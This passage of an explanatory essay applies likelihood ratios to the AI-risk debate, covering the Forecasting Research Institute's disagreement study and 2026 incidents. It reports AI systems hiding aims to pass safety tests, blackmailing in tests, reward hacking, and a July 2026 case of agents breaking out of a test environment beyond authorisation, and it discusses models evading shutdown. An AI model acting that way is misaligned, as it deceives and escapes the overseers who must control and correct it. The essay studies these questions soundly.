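odds of *H* after = odds of *H* before × *P*(*E*|*H*) / *P*(*E*|not *H*).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 20% chance that a pipe behind a wall is leaking, or odds of 1 to 4. Damp patches appear on 60% of walls with a leak and on 15% of walls without one. If she finds a patch, the ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the odds become even and the chance of a leak rises to 50%. If she finds none, the ratio is 40/85, and the chance falls to about 11%. If one result would raise the probability of a leak, the other must lower it, though often by less.

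Explaining away an AI system's good behaviour is legitimate to the extent that a harmful system would behave well about as often as a harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful system would pass a safety test 95% of the time by hiding its aims, and a harmless system would pass 99% of the time. A pass is then almost no evidence of harmlessness, but a failure is five times as likely from the harmful system. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat friendliness as weak evidence and alarming behaviour as strong evidence. But if friendliness were no evidence at all, because both kinds of system passed equally often, they would also fail equally often, and a failure would be no evidence either.

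Weak evidence can add up. If the tests were independent, a hundred passes in a row would favour the harmless system by about 62 to 1. But a system that can recognise tests will tend to pass all of them, so a hundred passes would then be hardly better evidence than one. Researchers therefore learn more from tests the system can't recognise, or from examining its internal workings, than from repeating the same test.

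Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an advanced model's apparent success on a test "may itself be evidence" of deception. Passing is evidence of deception only if deceptive systems pass more often than honest ones. This is conceivable, since an honest system might fail through clumsiness where a deceptive one would take care. But then failing would be evidence of honesty, so passing and failing the same test can't both count as evidence of deception.

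The result of such a test also depends on which rival hypothesis is used for comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares support their view with real incidents, such as models blackmailing people in tests, a model regularly cheating at programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler. They argue that one would expect such incidents if AI systems had "alien drives", but not if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, so "human drives" explain them at least as well.

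Both points can be correct. Suppose such incidents had an 80% chance of occurring if AI has alien drives, 80% if it has human ones, and 20% if it is easy to make nice. The incidents then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 4 to 1 but don't help distinguish alien drives from human ones. Barnett and colleagues find human drives reassuring, arguing that anyone who would accept superintelligent people should also accept superintelligent AI of similar character. But a person whom nobody could stop might do terrible things with entirely human motives.

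### What would change people's minds by 2030

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament by bringing together people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 22 participants, half of them sceptical and half concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts whose tournament forecasts of human extinction from AI had been below 1%. The concerned group were safety researchers and others who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

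A group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI risk forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own.

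The sceptics' final median of 0.12% is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned participants' 20% to odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming, would be enough, as would three that were each six times as likely. A concerned participant would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to reach 0.12%.

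The organisers wanted to find such evidence in advance. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds, usually by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives median answers to some of the questions. At the start, the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

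| Event by 2030 | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body concludes that leading models can plan to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
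| Two major powers are at war with each other for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The question about METR was the best at bringing the two sides together. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which implies that she thinks the finding is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. To reach 20%, she would still need further evidence that is about 25 times more likely if catastrophe is coming. The concerned group's median wouldn't change, partly because its members disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that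 there was less time to prepare, while others would be relieved that the tests had caught the problem.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the case of one sceptic at 0.2% and one concerned participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would move them to about 0.2% and 30.5%, so they would disagree more than before. A negative one would leave the sceptic where he was and lower the other to 19.4%. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the average gap after 2030 would be about

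0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points,

compared with 22.7 now. That is a reduction of about one point. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, it is about 5% of the disagreement. Most of the expected agreement comes from METR finding nothing and the concerned participant relaxing a little.

Some results that people often treat as important would barely change either group's forecasts. The concerned group thought it 65% likely that there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence by 2030, and the sceptics thought it 14% likely. Such examples would not change the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group. One concerned participant thought they would be easy to produce, which means they would appear whether or not the danger was real.

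It can also be unclear whether an event should raise or lower estimates of catastrophe. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The concerned group's estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% in the ten-minute version of the question but fell to 17% in the one-hour version. Both reactions make sense, because deadly accidents would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. But people who decide which reaction is right only after an accident can claim that the accident supports whatever they already believed.

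The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Relying on this question is reasonable if those people would only change their minds for good reasons. But the answer is second-hand evidence, and the other side may not trust it. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't affect their estimates.

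The Forecasting Research Institute hoped for better questions, but notes that if one answer could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. Participants considered each event separately, so nobody knows how they would react to several at once.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on research. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

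### The incidents of 2026

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went well beyond what anyone had authorised them to do. The sceptics had wanted to see this sort of real event before accepting theoretical arguments. The attack is evidence about the second link in the argument for catastrophe, whether systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend, and about the third, whether people can stop them. The cheating that METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence mainly about the second.

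None of the questions from 2023 fits the attack exactly. Breaking out of a test environment is a step towards the abilities in the METR question, but it doesn't show that a system could copy itself, support itself and evade shutdown outside it. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was marked, and it is debatable whether that counts as seeking power. Still, the concerned group gave much higher probabilities than the sceptics on the two closest questions, 25% compared with 1% on one and 30% compared with 5% on the other. If AI systems keep doing such things, the sceptics' forecasts about AI behaviour will look poor, even if their forecasts of extinction are sound.

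Both sides in the dispute over the book had predicted something like this attack. Yudkowsky and Soares had already cited a model's cheating as evidence for their theory. Less than eight months before the attack, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks were ones that existing systems already showed, such as flattering users and "reward hacking" (exploiting faults in how a task is marked). The attack was reward hacking on a far larger scale than anything they described, but since both sides expected this kind of behaviour, it does little to show which of them is right.

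How much the attack should change anyone's estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely she thought such an incident was if no catastrophe was coming. Suppose that, if one was coming, an incident like this had an 80% chance of happening by now. Someone who thought AI was faulty but fixable might have given it a 60% chance even without a coming catastrophe. The ratio of those chances, 80/60, raises an estimate of 0.12% to 0.16%, and one of 20% to 25%. Someone who thought developers would reliably contain their systems might have given it only 10%. For her the ratio is 8, which raises 0.12% to nearly 1%, and 20% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show how reasonable people can disagree about whether the attack is alarming.

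Seven hundred agents that joined the same attack are much closer to one observation than to 700, because they were in the same test and influenced each other. We also rarely hear about the many tests in which nothing goes badly wrong. With enough tests, even a rare fault will appear somewhere, so we can learn little from the number of incidents unless we know how many systems developers tested and in what conditions.

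Sceptics can reasonably describe the attack as a failure of containment. The developers put capable agents in an environment with a way out, and the agents used it. People could close it afterwards, and there was no lasting loss of control. Someone more worried can reply that the developers had believed the environment was secure, and that a more capable system would find faults they hadn't noticed. These views imply different outcomes over the next few years. If the problem is mostly careless containment, escapes should become rarer and smaller as companies learn, even while the systems improve, but if people's ability to control AI is falling behind, escapes should become more frequent or take longer to stop.

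### Evidence that lowers the estimate

People who raise their estimates after an AI system escapes should be willing to lower them when systems stay under control. In 2023, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, which means treating that response as 3.5 times as likely without a coming catastrophe as with one. The response is evidence about whether people will correct dangerous systems, and it came from institutions rather than laboratories.

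The main technical evidence is that alignment methods have worked on the systems we have. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this without a general solution to alignment, by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, much as engineers made cars and planes safer. If training produced wildly unpredictable aims, we should have expected controlling the models to be harder. Incidents that people contain without serious harm are also modest evidence of human control. They are only modest evidence because even someone who expects catastrophe would expect people to contain the early, weaker systems.

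The quality of this evidence is a problem. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. One person did all the coding, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even 28% would be low for work that people may rely on to release powerful systems. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish how often a general-purpose system will fail, because nobody can list every situation it might meet. Tests can still be informative, since we learn a lot from drug trials even though they can't cover every patient.

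Some of the alarming results on Yudkowsky and Soares's list come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that a model's response to strange, hostile inputs tells us much about its behaviour in ordinary use. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would blackmail anyone in practice. Safety tests are also limited, because good behaviour in a hundred situations doesn't show that the model would behave well in the next one.

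The absence of warning signs is usually weak evidence by itself. If METR or a similar body has found none of the abilities specified in the forecasting question by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to about 23%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 in favour of safety. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower her estimate to 2%, a ratio of about 16, but she gives such a solution only a 5% chance.

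Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking a necessary step in one route to disaster makes that route less likely, but that people have to examine the other routes before concluding that the overall risk is low. For example, a system that faithfully obeys its owner would be strong evidence against a takeover by AI, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an owner who wants to do harm.

### Links that no present observation reaches

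Researchers can measure growth in capability directly. They can also watch for unintended aims and failed corrections, but only in systems that people can still overpower. Yudkowsky and Soares think the greatest difficulty is that engineers can test their methods only "before", when an AI system is too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work the first time "after", when it could.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can learn from what goes wrong. This seems likely if progress is gradual, and it is a good reason to expect more useful evidence than we have now. But there would still be a first system able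 to take over, and nobody would have observed how it behaves when it can. Success with weaker systems would make success with that one more plausible without testing how it behaves.

Claims that a catastrophe would be irreversible are harder to test. The attack on Hugging Face did no permanent harm to civilisation, so people still have to rely on indirect evidence such as past wars and epidemics.

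Some of the disagreement is also about dates that no answer in 2030 could settle. In the 2023 project, the median probability that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including mass death and widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. People who nearly agree about the next thousand years can therefore disagree widely about this century, and a few uneventful years would be consistent with both views.

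Even a disaster much worse than any so far would leave a wide gap between Carlsmith's forecast and the superforecasters', because they disagree mainly about what would happen after a trillion dollars of damage.
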